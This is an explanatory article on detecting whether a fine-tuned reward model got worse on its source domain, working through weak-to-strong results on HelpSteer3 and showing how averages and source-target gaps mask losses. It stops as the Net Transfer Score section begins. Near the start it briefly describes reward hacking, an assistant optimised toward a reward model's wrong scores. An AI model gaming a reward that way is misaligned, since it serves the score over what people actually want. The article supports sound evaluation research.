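# Measuring whether a fine-tuned reward model has got worse on its source domain

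## Reward models, fine-tuning and the two kinds of test set

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, higher for a better answer. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of making a language model behave as a helpful assistant. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, describes the process. People compare several answers to the same prompt and pick the ones they like better. The reward model learns to predict their picks. The assistant then trains against the reward model, which makes high-scoring answers more frequent.

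Errors in the reward model carry over to the assistant. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that a reward model learns from a fixed set of human comparisons, but during RLHF it has to score answers that may look quite different. Where its scores are wrong, training still optimises the assistant for them, and the gap between the score and what people want can widen. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation.

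Developers rarely train a reward model from scratch. They usually fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing its training on a chosen dataset. Fine-tuning can make a reward model better on one kind of data and worse on another, which is a particular problem when the model gets worse on the data where it should be strongest. Measuring such a decline requires first defining "worse" and choosing which data to test on.

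### Learning from comparisons

Each training example for a reward model contains a prompt, an answer that the annotators preferred and an answer that they rejected. The annotators don't have to give answers numerical scores. The model is typically a language model with one extra layer on top, which turns its internal state into a single number.

To get from scores to choices, reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons. Write r⁺ for the score of the preferred answer and r⁻ for the score of the rejected one. The probability that a person prefers the first answer is then

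p = σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and it gives 0.5 when the two scores are equal. Training is meant to reduce the loss, which for one comparison is −log p (with the natural logarithm). The loss on a dataset is the average over its comparisons.

Suppose a model gives 1.2 to the preferred answer and 0.4 to the rejected one. The difference is 0.8, so p is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the difference would be −0.8, p would be 0.31 and the loss would be 1.17. In both cases, training raises the score of the preferred answer and lowers the other, but the loss is steeper when the scores are in the wrong order. Its slope with respect to the score difference is −(1 − p), which has a size of 0.69 for the wrongly ordered pair and 0.31 for the correctly ordered one.

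The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the result, so nobody can judge a reward model by how high its scores are.

Reward models are usually evaluated by pairwise accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%. A comparison counts as correct whenever p in the formula is above 0.5, so 0.51 counts as much as 0.99. Halving all of a model's score differences would therefore change its loss but not its accuracy. Accuracy also measures agreement with the labels rather than the quality of the answers. A reward model with 75% accuracy disagrees with the label on one comparison in four, and some of those labels may be wrong.

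### Source and target domain

A domain is a kind of data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines a domain of preference data as having its own prompts, response styles, annotation protocol and quirks. The source domain is the one the model trained on, where it should be strongest. A target domain is a different one where its developers also want it to work well. Each has its own test set of comparisons kept out of training. The source test set shows whether the model learned the preferences in its training data, and the target test set shows whether those preferences still apply to other data.

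Researchers use these words in two situations, and a source-domain regression is not quite the same thing in both.

Often people have preference labels for one kind of data (the source) and few or none for the kind they care about (the target). *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) gives examples in which the source is English, clean text or short fragments of argument, and the corresponding target is Korean, internet posts full of spelling mistakes or whole student essays. The reward model learns preferences from the source and is then used to score the target. Wu and Choudhury's method also uses unlabelled target texts during training. Le and colleagues keep every target example out of training, which is known as zero-shot transfer.

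The two domains can differ in their prompts or their responses, and Lin and colleagues tested these shifts separately. For the prompt shift, they trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. For the response shift, they kept the same kind of prompt but had a different language model write the answers. Most pairs of public datasets differ in both prompts and responses, and also in who labelled them.

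A reward model trained on the source domain in this way has no earlier version to compare it with, because the language model it was trained from produced no reward scores. The evaluator has to choose another reward model as the reference model and measure gains and losses against it. A source-domain regression then means that the new model's accuracy on the source test set is lower than the reference model's, even though the new model was trained on source data.

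In the other situation, developers train a working reward model further on a new domain and hope that it keeps its existing abilities. *HPSv3++* (2026), for example, extends an image reward model to the output of newer image generators while trying to preserve its original ability to predict people's preferences. Its developers warn that fine-tuning directly on the new data may lead to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. When a training step that would help on the new data points against a reference direction meant to protect the old ability, their method removes the conflicting part and applies the rest.

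*FLoRA* (2025) addresses the same danger in robotics, where a trained reward model has to adapt to new human preferences on simulated tasks such as closing a drawer. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, lists catastrophic forgetting among the obstacles to systems that keep learning from new feedback.

When fine-tuning starts from a working reward model, the natural reference model is that model before the extra training. The source domain is the old data, and the target domain is the new data. If the model scored 80% on the old test set before the extra training and 77% after it, its source-domain regression is 3 percentage points, regardless of any gain on the new data.

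The likely causes of a regression also differ. When the extra training uses only new data, nothing in that data corrects the model for getting old comparisons wrong, so the likely cause is forgetting. When the model trains on the source domain itself, a regression there is surprising and must be explained by the labels, the training method or an unusually good reference model. The worked example comes from a set-up designed around faulty labels.

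### Weak-to-strong training

Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong training as a stand-in for a problem that nobody could yet study directly. RLHF works when people can tell good behaviour from bad. If a future system writes a million lines of complicated code, people will not be able to check reliably whether it follows their intentions or is safe to run, so their labels will contain mistakes. The experiment uses a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the future system.

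A weak-to-strong experiment needs three models. The weak supervisor is a small model that trains on the original labels and then labels new examples. The student is a larger model that trains on the weak supervisor's labels, including its mistakes. The strong ceiling is the same larger model trained on the original labels, and it gives an idea of how well the student could have done with good supervision.

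With unlimited data and a perfect fit to its supervisor's labels, a student would copy every error and end up exactly as good as the supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped students would do better, because a large pretrained model may already contain most of the relevant knowledge, so that the weak labels only have to bring it out. Their students, from the GPT-4 family, beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On a proprietary dataset for ChatGPT's reward models, though, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on that data often rose and then fell, well before it had gone through the training data once. Burns and colleagues interpreted the fall as the student beginning to fit its supervisor's errors.

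They acknowledge that the analogy has gaps. A future system will probably have a detailed picture of human behaviour and might imitate human mistakes more readily than today's models imitate a small model's mistakes. Today's models have also been trained on a great deal of text by competent humans, which may make their abilities easier to bring out than superhuman abilities would be.

### The HelpSteer3 example

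The accuracies used as the worked example come from a preprint by Le and colleagues, which also defines the Net Transfer Score, a measure that penalizes a model for source-domain losses. The source domain is HelpSteer3, and the two target domains are Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback. All three compare answers from AI assistants, broadly on helpfulness, but they were created in very different ways.

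Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference* how they built the source dataset. Three to five annotators judged each pair of answers on a scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other. The team kept the three judgements that agreed most, threw out pairs on which even those three diverged widely, and averaged the three judgements for each remaining pair. Tied pairs stayed in the public release, but the team did not train reward models on them. For Anthropic Helpful, crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful of two responses (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). For UltraFeedback, OpenAI's GPT-4, rather than people, rated four answers per prompt on aspects such as truthfulness and how well they followed the instruction (*UltraFeedback*, 2023).

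Wang and colleagues, who admittedly have a dataset of their own to recommend, think less of the other two. They fault the older human-labelled data for weak models and limited quality control, and they note that UltraFeedback can be no better than GPT-4's judgement, which got 86.0% on a common test for reward models. The texts differ in length as well, as Le and colleagues' counts show (a token is a word or a piece of one):

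| Dataset | Role | Source of the labels | Test comparisons | Mean prompt, tokens | Mean preferred answer, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | source | several annotators per pair, graded | 915 | 565 | 389 |
| Anthropic Helpful | target | crowdworkers, one of two | 2,332 | 162 | 56 |
| UltraFeedback | target | GPT-4 ratings | 1,728 | 182 | 275 |

The weak supervisor is a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, and the students and the strong ceiling start from a Llama model with about 8 billion. Le and colleagues divided 17,708 HelpSteer3 training comparisons into two halves. The weak supervisor trained on the human labels of one half and then labelled the other half for the students. Its labels are probabilities. If it gives the first answer a probability q of being the better one, and the student gives it p, the student's loss in the plain version of the training is

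−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p equals q. The student thus learns the supervisor's doubts along with its verdicts. Where the supervisor puts only 0.31 on the answer that people preferred, the loss pulls the student towards the wrong side.

Le and colleagues trained four students, each by a different method:

- The naive student trained directly on the weak supervisor's labels with the loss above.
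- The confidence-based student had an additional loss term, devised by Burns and colleagues, that strengthens its confidence in its own predictions even where they contradict the supervisor.
- The SEAM student learned from labels made in two steps, following Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*: the large pretrained model writes out reasoning based on principles such as objectivity, and the weak model reads it and picks the better answer.
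- The ANCHOR student, trained by Le and colleagues' own method, used the naive loss plus a penalty for letting its internal representations of the answers drift from those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model.

Each figure below is a pairwise accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Model | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful (target) | UltraFeedback (target) |
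|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.03 | 52.96 | 63.89 |
| Naive student | 75.74 | 54.42 | 68.69 |
| Confidence-based student | 71.91 | 61.02 | 71.53 |
| SEAM student | 58.36 | 62.91 | 70.14 |
| ANCHOR student | 77.60 | 61.15 | 71.82 |
| Strong ceiling | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |

The weak supervisor in the top row is the reference model. One percentage point in the HelpSteer3 column is about nine of the 915 test comparisons.

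## How one accuracy figure hides a loss on the source domain

The SEAM student scored 58.36% on HelpSteer3, where its weak supervisor scored 74.03%. Its source gain (student accuracy minus reference accuracy on the source domain) is therefore −15.67 percentage points, or about 143 fewer correct answers out of 915. The student is only about 8 points above random guessing on the kind of data it trained on. Le and colleagues give each domain its own column, which makes the loss obvious, but it would be much harder to see if the columns were combined into one number.

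There are four common ways to summarize a model's accuracy across domains in one figure. Pooled accuracy is the share of all 4,975 test comparisons that the model gets right. The three-domain mean gives each dataset equal weight. The target mean leaves out HelpSteer3, the source dataset, and averages the other two. The gap is source accuracy minus accuracy on a target dataset, here Anthropic Helpful, and people tend to read a small gap as a sign that the model performs well on new data.

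| Model | Source gain | Pooled accuracy | Three-domain mean | Target mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | (reference) | 60.63 | 63.63 | 58.43 | 21.07 |
| Naive student | +1.71 | 63.30 | 66.28 | 61.56 | 21.32 |
| Confidence-based student | −2.12 | 66.67 | 68.15 | 66.28 | 10.89 |
| SEAM student | −15.67 | 64.58 | 63.80 | 66.53 | −4.55 |
| ANCHOR student | +3.57 | 67.88 | 70.19 | 66.49 | 16.45 |

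SEAM looks better than its supervisor on all four summaries, and on two of them it looks like the best student.

### Averages that include the source domain

Pooled accuracy rose from 60.63% for the supervisor to 64.58% for the SEAM student. The SEAM student got about 143 fewer comparisons right on HelpSteer3, but 232 more on Anthropic Helpful and 108 more on UltraFeedback, for a net gain of 197. A developer with only the pooled figures would conclude that the training had worked quite well, and would even prefer SEAM to the naive student, which improved on all three datasets but had a pooled accuracy of only 63.30%.

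Any weighted average can mislead in this way. If the weights add up to 1, the change in the average is the sum of each domain's gain multiplied by its weight. For SEAM's pooled accuracy, that is

(0.184 × −15.67) + (0.469 × 9.95) + (0.347 × 6.25) = 3.95 points.

The average goes up whenever the weighted gains are larger than the weighted loss, however large the loss is. With these weights, SEAM's accuracy on HelpSteer3 could have dropped by 37 points before its pooled accuracy fell below the supervisor's. Its HelpSteer3 accuracy would then have been about 37%, which is worse than random guessing.

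Pooled accuracy weights each dataset by the size of its test set. Anthropic Helpful has 2,332 test comparisons and HelpSteer3 has 915, so Anthropic Helpful counts for about two and a half times as much, regardless of how much each kind of data matters to the developer. If the HelpSteer3 test set had contained 2,200 comparisons and the accuracies on each dataset had stayed the same, SEAM's pooled accuracy would have been slightly lower than its supervisor's.

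The three-domain mean avoids this dependence on size. It still rises for SEAM, though by less than 0.2 points, because the two target gains add up to 16.20 and the source loss is 15.67. If the source had a weight of 35% instead of 33.3%, with the rest split evenly between the targets, the average would have fallen. Under equal weighting, each extra target dataset also reduces the source's weight. With nine targets, the source would have a tenth of the weight, and SEAM's loss would take less than 1.6 points off the mean.

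SEAM has the lowest three-domain mean of the four students, so a developer comparing them would probably reject it without learning that it had got much worse on the source domain. The confidence-based student's loss of 2.12 points on HelpSteer3 is harder to notice, because its three-domain mean is 4.5 points above the supervisor's and it beats the naive student on every summary in the table.

### Averages that leave it out

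Researchers who care about transfer often report only the target domains. By that measure SEAM comes first, with a target mean of 66.53% against ANCHOR's 66.49%. The 0.04-point difference is meaningless because the standard deviations of these accuracies between training runs were around half a point. The two students therefore look equally good, even though ANCHOR is 19 points better on HelpSteer3.

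The same experiment with a second family of models, Alibaba's Qwen, gives a clearer example. The SEAM student scored 64.15% on HelpSteer3, 11.59 points below its supervisor's 75.74%. But its target mean was 70.42%, more than 5 points ahead of the next student, so anyone choosing by target mean would have picked it. Pooled accuracy and the three-domain mean also rose, by 3.7 and 0.8 points.

A target mean is a reasonable summary for developers who will never again use the model on source-domain data. They need to have decided this beforehand, because the target mean doesn't show whether the model has got worse on the source domain.

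### The gap between source and target

A gap looks like a safer choice because it does include the source domain. Unfortunately, it counts source accuracy in the wrong direction. When a new model replaces the reference model,

change in gap = source gain − target gain.

The gap is source accuracy minus target accuracy, so a loss on the source narrows it as much as an equal gain on the target. SEAM's gap on Anthropic Helpful fell by 25.62 points, from 21.07 to −4.55, and 15.67 of those points came from lower accuracy on HelpSteer3, the source. The naive student improved on both datasets, but its gap is slightly wider than its supervisor's because it improved a little more on the source. ANCHOR's gap of 16.45 looks worse than SEAM's, although the two students' accuracies on Anthropic Helpful differ by less than 2 points.

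Ignoring the minus sign doesn't help, because 4.55 is still the smallest gap in the table. On UltraFeedback, the confidence-based student has the gap closest to zero, at 0.38, and it is the other student that lost accuracy on the source.

There is also no particular reason to aim for a gap of zero, because the tests differ in difficulty. When Le and colleagues trained the large Llama model on each dataset's original labels and tested it on the same dataset, it scored 79.34% on HelpSteer3 and 72.64% on Anthropic Helpful. A model that matched direct training on both tests would therefore have a gap of 6.7 points.

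Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, report gaps for policies, the models that write answers, rather than for reward models. In one of their experiments the source task is summarising Reddit posts and the target task is summarising news articles. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano compares each summary with one from the original dataset, and the win rate is the percentage of cases in which it prefers the policy's version. They first fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on example Reddit summaries, then continued in one of several ways using preferences about Reddit summaries:

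| Further training | Reddit win rate (source) | News win rate (target) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |
| GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |
| DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains the policy against a reward model. GRPO is a variant of PPO that grades each answer against other answers to the same prompt. DPO trains directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model.

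PPO lowered the policy's win rate on Reddit summaries by 15.27 points, to marginally below the 44.97 that the Llama model scored before any fine-tuning. Yet the average of the two win rates rose from 47.82 to 52.00, while the gap between them went from clearly positive to clearly negative. Karouzos and colleagues describe this as partial forgetting of the source and attribute some of it to PPO's known instability in training. The other model they tested, OLMo-3-7B, improved on Reddit after the same steps, from 43.09 to 48.21, so this single case of source loss is a poor basis for any general claim about PPO.

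The table is more useful for showing how gaps between source and target scores can mislead. The three further-trained policies score within 2 points of one another on news articles, but their gaps span 47 points, nearly all because of their Reddit scores. In this experiment, DPO did about as well as the others on the target and far better on the source, yet Karouzos and colleagues cite its wide gap as evidence that it over-specialises to the source domain. Ranking the three policies from smallest to largest signed gap would order them from worst to best on Reddit summaries.

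### When the source figure hides a target loss

Reporting only source accuracy leads to the opposite error. Le and colleagues also ran their experiment on harmlessness datasets. In one set of runs, the source was PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of comparisons between safer and less safe answers. The Qwen student trained with SEAM raised source accuracy from 87.97% to 91.33%, the best result of the four students and higher than the 88.05% that the strong ceiling achieved with the original labels.

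On Anthropic Harmless, a set of human comparisons in which the less harmful response counts as the preferred one, the same student dropped from 63.58% to 55.09%, not far above guessing. It also lost 2.67 points on RAIL, a dataset that grades answers on several criteria for responsible AI. A developer who had checked only the source would have chosen the student with the worst results on both targets. (SEAM, incidentally, doesn't always damage the source domain. Its large losses on HelpSteer3 became a gain here.)

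Gains and losses can also cancel out across the target datasets. When Le and colleagues used ANCHOR to train the Qwen student on HelpSteer3, accuracy rose by 0.33 points on the source and 4.69 on UltraFeedback but fell by 2.61 on Anthropic Helpful, so the target mean still rose by about a point. They tried other strengths of ANCHOR's penalty and applied it to other layers of the network, but accuracy on Anthropic Helpful still fell. The strong ceiling also scored about a point below the weak supervisor on that dataset, so faulty labels can't fully explain the fall.

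### Reward models for a speciality

Developers who adapt a working reward model to a speciality face the same reporting problem, with general ability as the source domain. They are most likely to advertise the model's accuracy on the speciality.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) studied this early on in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model as a general reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then fine-tuned it for one of four styles: academic, business, entertainment or literary. For the fine-tuning, they had ChatGPT answer each question in all four styles and treated the answer in the chosen style as the preferred one.

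They tracked general accuracy during that stage and saw it decline. They preserved more of it by using a wider range of general data in the middle stage, or by adding a loss term in the last stage that trained the model to predict the text of the preferred answers as well as to score them. But their table of final results covers only the four new styles. Plain fine-tuning has the highest average there, at 83.07%, followed by the version with the extra loss term at 82.90% and the version with more varied general data at 82.16%. A developer who went by those averages would choose the version that had lost the most general accuracy, for a gain of less than 1 point on the new styles.

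Cheng and colleagues measured general accuracy as the geometric mean of the helpfulness and harmlessness accuracies (the square root of their product), so a rise in one could still cancel a fall in the other.

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an existing reward model on the preferences of individual users. They tested it before and after on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how well reward models judge chat, reasoning and safety. For two of their three datasets, the model got considerably better at predicting the user's preferences but considerably worse at judging reasoning and safety, with declines of up to 20%. They call this the personalization tax.

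Neither kind of accuracy changed much on the third dataset, which consisted of Reddit summaries judged by five people. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the five mostly agreeing, which left little to personalise. Both datasets with large declines were synthetic. In one, eight existing reward models stood in for users, and the other used simulated users with deliberately opposed tastes. Real users may well disagree less, so 20% could overstate the usual decline.

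Averages over users can hide losses too. In the dataset with eight simulated users, the majority's choice matched one user's preferences only 33% of the time. Dong and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's combined preferences failed to capture what that user wanted. A good average accuracy over all eight users would not show this failure.

Specialised training doesn't always come at a general cost. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained a reward model on programming problems alone, with solutions that passed every test as the preferred answers. They compared it with SkyworkRM, a general reward model of the same size, on a benchmark called RM-Bench:

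| Category | SkyworkRM | CodeScaler | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80.6 | 83.0 | +2.4 |
| Maths | 75.0 | 79.9 | +4.9 |
| Code | 73.6 | 76.9 | +3.3 |
| Safety | 96.5 | 96.4 | −0.1 |
| Average | 81.4 | 84.1 | +2.7 |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that learning to judge code improves a model's judgement in general. Their evidence on this point is weaker than Dong and colleagues' because it compares two reward models rather than one model before and after extra training. AceCodeRM-7B, another reward model for code in the same comparison, scored below SkyworkRM in all four categories, including code.

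CodeScaler's average accuracy rose by 2.7 points, which is a fair summary of its results, but readers can only tell that from the scores for each category. The average would have risen by the same amount if safety accuracy had fallen by 10 points and the other three categories had each risen by about 7.

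## Choosing the reference model and the test sets

"Worse" means worse than a particular reference model on a particular test set, so an evaluator has to choose both before looking for a source-domain regression. For example, CodeScaler's 2.7-point gain over SkyworkRM would have been larger against AceCodeRM-7B and might have been a loss against a stronger model.

### Four possible reference models

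Weak-to-strong experiments usually use the weak supervisor as the reference, because they test whether a student can do better than the model that labelled its data. If the student scores lower than the supervisor on the source domain, the developer would have got more source comparisons right by keeping the smaller supervisor.

The reward model before further tuning is the right reference for measuring the effect of that tuning, because any difference between the two models comes from the tuning or from chance. The worked example has no model from before the tuning.

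Developers deciding whether to replace a reward model should compare the new model with the one now in use, which may or may not be the model the tuning started from. The original model is also worth keeping as a second reference, because comparing each update only with the last one can hide a slow decline. If five updates in a row each lose 0.5 points on the source domain, each loss may look harmless, but the fifth model is 2.5 points below the original.

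The strong ceiling helps measure how much accuracy the student lost by learning from weak labels. It is a demanding reference for accepting or rejecting a model. Reliable labels don't exist in the situation that weak-to-strong experiments imitate, so nobody could train the ceiling and use it instead of the student.

On HelpSteer3, the naive student is 1.71 points above the weak supervisor but 3.60 points below the strong ceiling. The table shows each student's source gain against three references. The middle column is for the case where the naive student is the version now in use.

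| Student | Against weak supervisor (74.03) | Against naive student (75.74) | Against strong ceiling (79.34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1.71 | 0.00 | −3.60 |
| Confidence-based | −2.12 | −3.83 | −7.43 |
| SEAM | −15.67 | −17.38 | −20.98 |
| ANCHOR | +3.57 | +1.86 | −1.74 |

Changing the reference moves all four gains by the same amount, so their order stays the same. But the number of students with a regression changes, from two against the weak supervisor to all four against the strong ceiling.

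### Poor references

A poor reference model can make any student appear not to have got worse on the source domain. Le and colleagues also trained a SEAM student on Anthropic Helpful, and it scored only 58.25% on HelpSteer3. If that model were the reference, all four students in the table would show a source gain, with the table's SEAM student gaining 0.11 points.

Nobody would choose that reference in good faith, but reasonable choices can also change the conclusion. The weak supervisor in the Qwen experiments, which has about 1.7 billion parameters, scored 75.74% on HelpSteer3, the same accuracy as the naive Llama student. The student's gain of 1.71 points would therefore be zero if the Qwen supervisor were the reference.

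Gains on the target domain also depend on the reference. The Llama supervisor scored 52.96% on Anthropic Helpful, barely above guessing. Le and colleagues report that the preferred answer is the longer one in 59% of that dataset's comparisons. A rule that always picked the longer answer would therefore probably beat both the supervisor and the naive student, which scored 54.42%. The other three students gained 8 to 10 points over the supervisor but are only 2 to 4 points better than the length rule.

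An evaluator should report the reference model's own accuracy alongside the gains, and ideally the accuracy of a simple rule and of another good model of similar size. It is better to choose the reference before seeing any results, because an evaluator who chooses later can make a disappointing model look better by changing the reference.

### Building the test sets

Developers have to keep the source test set out of both the reference model's training and the new model's. They also need a separate validation set for decisions such as when to stop training. If they use the test set for this, they will tend to pick settings that happen to suit it, and the measured accuracy will be too high.

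Le and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training data for validation when a dataset had no validation split. They used the HelpSteer3 validation set to choose among three strengths for ANCHOR's penalty, then kept that strength for every dataset and both model families. They ruled out using target examples for this tuning, as they did for training.

Another of their experiments shows why tuning on the targets would be a mistake. They tried three strengths of L2-SP, a penalty for moving the student's weights away from their pretrained values:

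| L2-SP strength | Source gain | Target gain, Anthropic Helpful | Target gain, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.30 | 5.63 | 7.33 |
| 0.0001 | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| 0.00001 | 2.26 | 6.16 | 7.58 |

Someone who picked the best strength separately for each target would report gains of 6.16 and 9.03, but none of the three models achieved both.

A target dataset must also be new to every model in the comparison. *UltraFeedback* tests several reward models on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons from OpenAI, and leaves out the WebGPT scores of two models that had trained on that dataset.

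Two datasets with different names can share prompts. UltraFeedback includes 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues used the same collection for the programming and multilingual parts of HelpSteer3. If a model is trained on all of HelpSteer3, some prompts in the UltraFeedback test set might therefore also be in its training data. For the general and science parts, Wang and colleagues used WildChat to avoid overlap with their previous dataset.

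Le and colleagues say they removed tied pairs but don't mention checking for shared prompts. They used 18,623 HelpSteer3 comparisons for training and testing together, which is very close to the 18,638 in the dataset's general part. If they used only that part, the overlap with UltraFeedback is probably small, but this is a guess from the counts.

The simplest check is to search for identical prompts, ignoring capital letters and spacing, and remove the matches from the test set. Reworded prompts take more work to find. Training and test prompts can also overlap when both sets come from one dataset. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts but 340,000 pairs of answers, so splitting by prompt is safer than splitting the pairs at random, which would put many prompts in both sets.

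Each domain also needs enough test comparisons of its own, because a large target test set doesn't make the estimate of source accuracy more precise. Whether HelpSteer3's 915 comparisons are enough depends on how small a loss the evaluator needs to detect.

### Datasets with the same label

All three datasets in the worked example are about helpfulness, but a reward model trained on one would have a lot to adjust to in the others. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens, about three and a half times as long as Anthropic Helpful's, and its preferred answers are about seven times as long as Anthropic Helpful's preferred answers.

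The answers came from different models as well. Wang and colleagues used 17 models that were popular in August 2024. Most of the Anthropic answers came from 52-billion-parameter language models that the company had built by 2022. UltraFeedback also used 17 models, but they were from an earlier generation and ranged in ability from GPT-4 down to the much weaker Alpaca-7B.

The annotators also followed different rules, so an answer could easily win under one set and lose under another. HelpSteer3's annotators had written guidelines and had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, as *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated answers on honesty as well as helpfulness.

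The reward model may therefore have low accuracy on a target dataset because it learned a different standard, rather than because it is making mistakes. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much each of these differences contributes to their results.

Test sets that change one thing at a time make this easier. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model trained on English summaries and translated its test data into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.29% when they translated only the prompts, to 65.69% when they translated only the answers, and to 64.44% when they translated both. A good translation shouldn't change which summary is better, so the original labels still apply and most of the drop comes from the reward model. The experiment covers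 only one reward model, and an old one by now, but it suggests that unfamiliar answers reduce accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts do.

The choice of test set can reverse a comparison between two kinds of reward model. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models. Explicit reward models have the usual extra layer that produces a score. Implicit ones score an answer by how much more probable it is under the fine-tuned language model than under the original. The explicit models were usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated UltraFeedback answers, but the implicit models did as well or better on maths and code.

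### How much to blame on the weak labels

When a student does badly on a target, the weak labels may be at fault, or the source data may simply be poor preparation for that target. Le and colleagues separate the two by adding another model to the comparison, a large one trained on the target's own original labels. They divide the student's distance from this target-trained model into two parts:

target-trained model − student = (target-trained model − strong ceiling) + (strong ceiling − student).

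Every term is an accuracy on the target test set. The strong ceiling model trained on the source domain's original labels, so the first part of the shortfall remains even with good source labels. The second part is the additional shortfall that comes with weak supervision.

On Anthropic Helpful, the Llama target-trained model scored 72.64%, the strong ceiling from HelpSteer3 scored 60.98% and the naive student scored 54.42%. The student was 18.22 points behind the target-trained model, with 11.66 points between the target-trained model and the ceiling and 6.56 between the ceiling and the student. Perfect HelpSteer3 labels would have closed only about a third of the gap.

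Averaged over all 24 combinations of source, target and model family, the results were:

| Student | Remains with original source labels | Due to weak supervision | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5.22 | 1.15 | 6.37 |
| Confidence-based | 5.22 | 1.05 | 6.27 |
| SEAM | 5.22 | 2.83 | 8.05 |
| ANCHOR | 5.22 | 0.23 | 5.45 |

For all four students, most of the distance would remain even with better source labels. Reducing it further would require source data more like the target, or some target data. The naive and ANCHOR students learned from the same weak labels, so the difference in the second part, 1.15 versus 0.23, comes from the training method and not from additional label errors.

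The average of 5.22 covers very different cases. In Le and colleagues' accuracies, the first part averages 8.4 points for the helpfulness datasets but only 2.0 for the harmlessness datasets. It is negative in every case on PKU-SafeRLHF, where models trained on either of the other harmlessness datasets beat the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself by between 3 and 7 points. Training on the target dataset therefore does not always produce the best model for it.

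Anthropic Helpful also has about six and a half times as many training comparisons as HelpSteer3, which may explain some of the 11.66 points.

On the source test set, the first part is zero by definition, because the target-trained model and the strong ceiling are the same model. The whole distance therefore comes from weak supervision and the training method. For the SEAM student on HelpSteer3, the distance is 20.98 points, and unfamiliar test data can't explain it.

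### When the supervisor doesn't know the data

In Le and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor and the student train on the same kind of data, and the distribution shifts only at the target test. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) put the shift earlier, between the supervisor's training data and the student's. They had in mind human experts who must label unfamiliar material, such as a radiologist reading scans from a different kind of machine.

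Jeon and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier trained on ordinary photographs, as the weak supervisor. It labelled photographs that had been altered with one of 19 artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur or frost. A stronger pretrained network then learned from these labels and was tested on other images with the same corruptions. The student's training and test data therefore matched, and only the supervisor was used on images unlike its training data.

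On 11 of the 19 corruptions, the student did worse than its supervisor. That count comes from averaging two versions of the experiment. With AlexNet as it was, the student fell behind on 6 corruptions, and with AlexNet's final layer retrained, it fell behind on 14. (One of the 14 is doubtful: for fog, the published accuracies put the student slightly ahead, but the score calculated from them is negative.)

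The supervisor was a weak reference. In the second version, it correctly classified only 4.68% of the images with Gaussian noise, and the student 3.90%. A network of the student's type trained on the correct labels got 40.10%. Most of the student's drops in accuracy were small in percentage points, but a student that stays close to such a weak supervisor has learned very little.

These are source-domain regressions by the definitions used here for reward models, because the student did worse than the reference on the kind of data it trained on. Testing only on clean photographs, the supervisor's training domain, would have missed them. When the supervisor and student train on different data, the source test set has to match the student's training data.

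Image corruptions are very different from preferences between answers, and Jeon and colleagues did not find the same failure on a preference task. Their supervisors learned from comparisons about helpfulness and then labelled comparisons about harmlessness. The student was a language model that wrote answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged them. The student's win rate was 61.38%, slightly above the weak model's 59.82%.

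## The Net Transfer Score, step by step

Le and colleagues designed the Net Transfer Score (NTS) to penalise a student that improves on new data while getting worse on the data it trained on. Calculating it requires four accuracies: the student's and the reference model's, each on the source test set and on one target test set.

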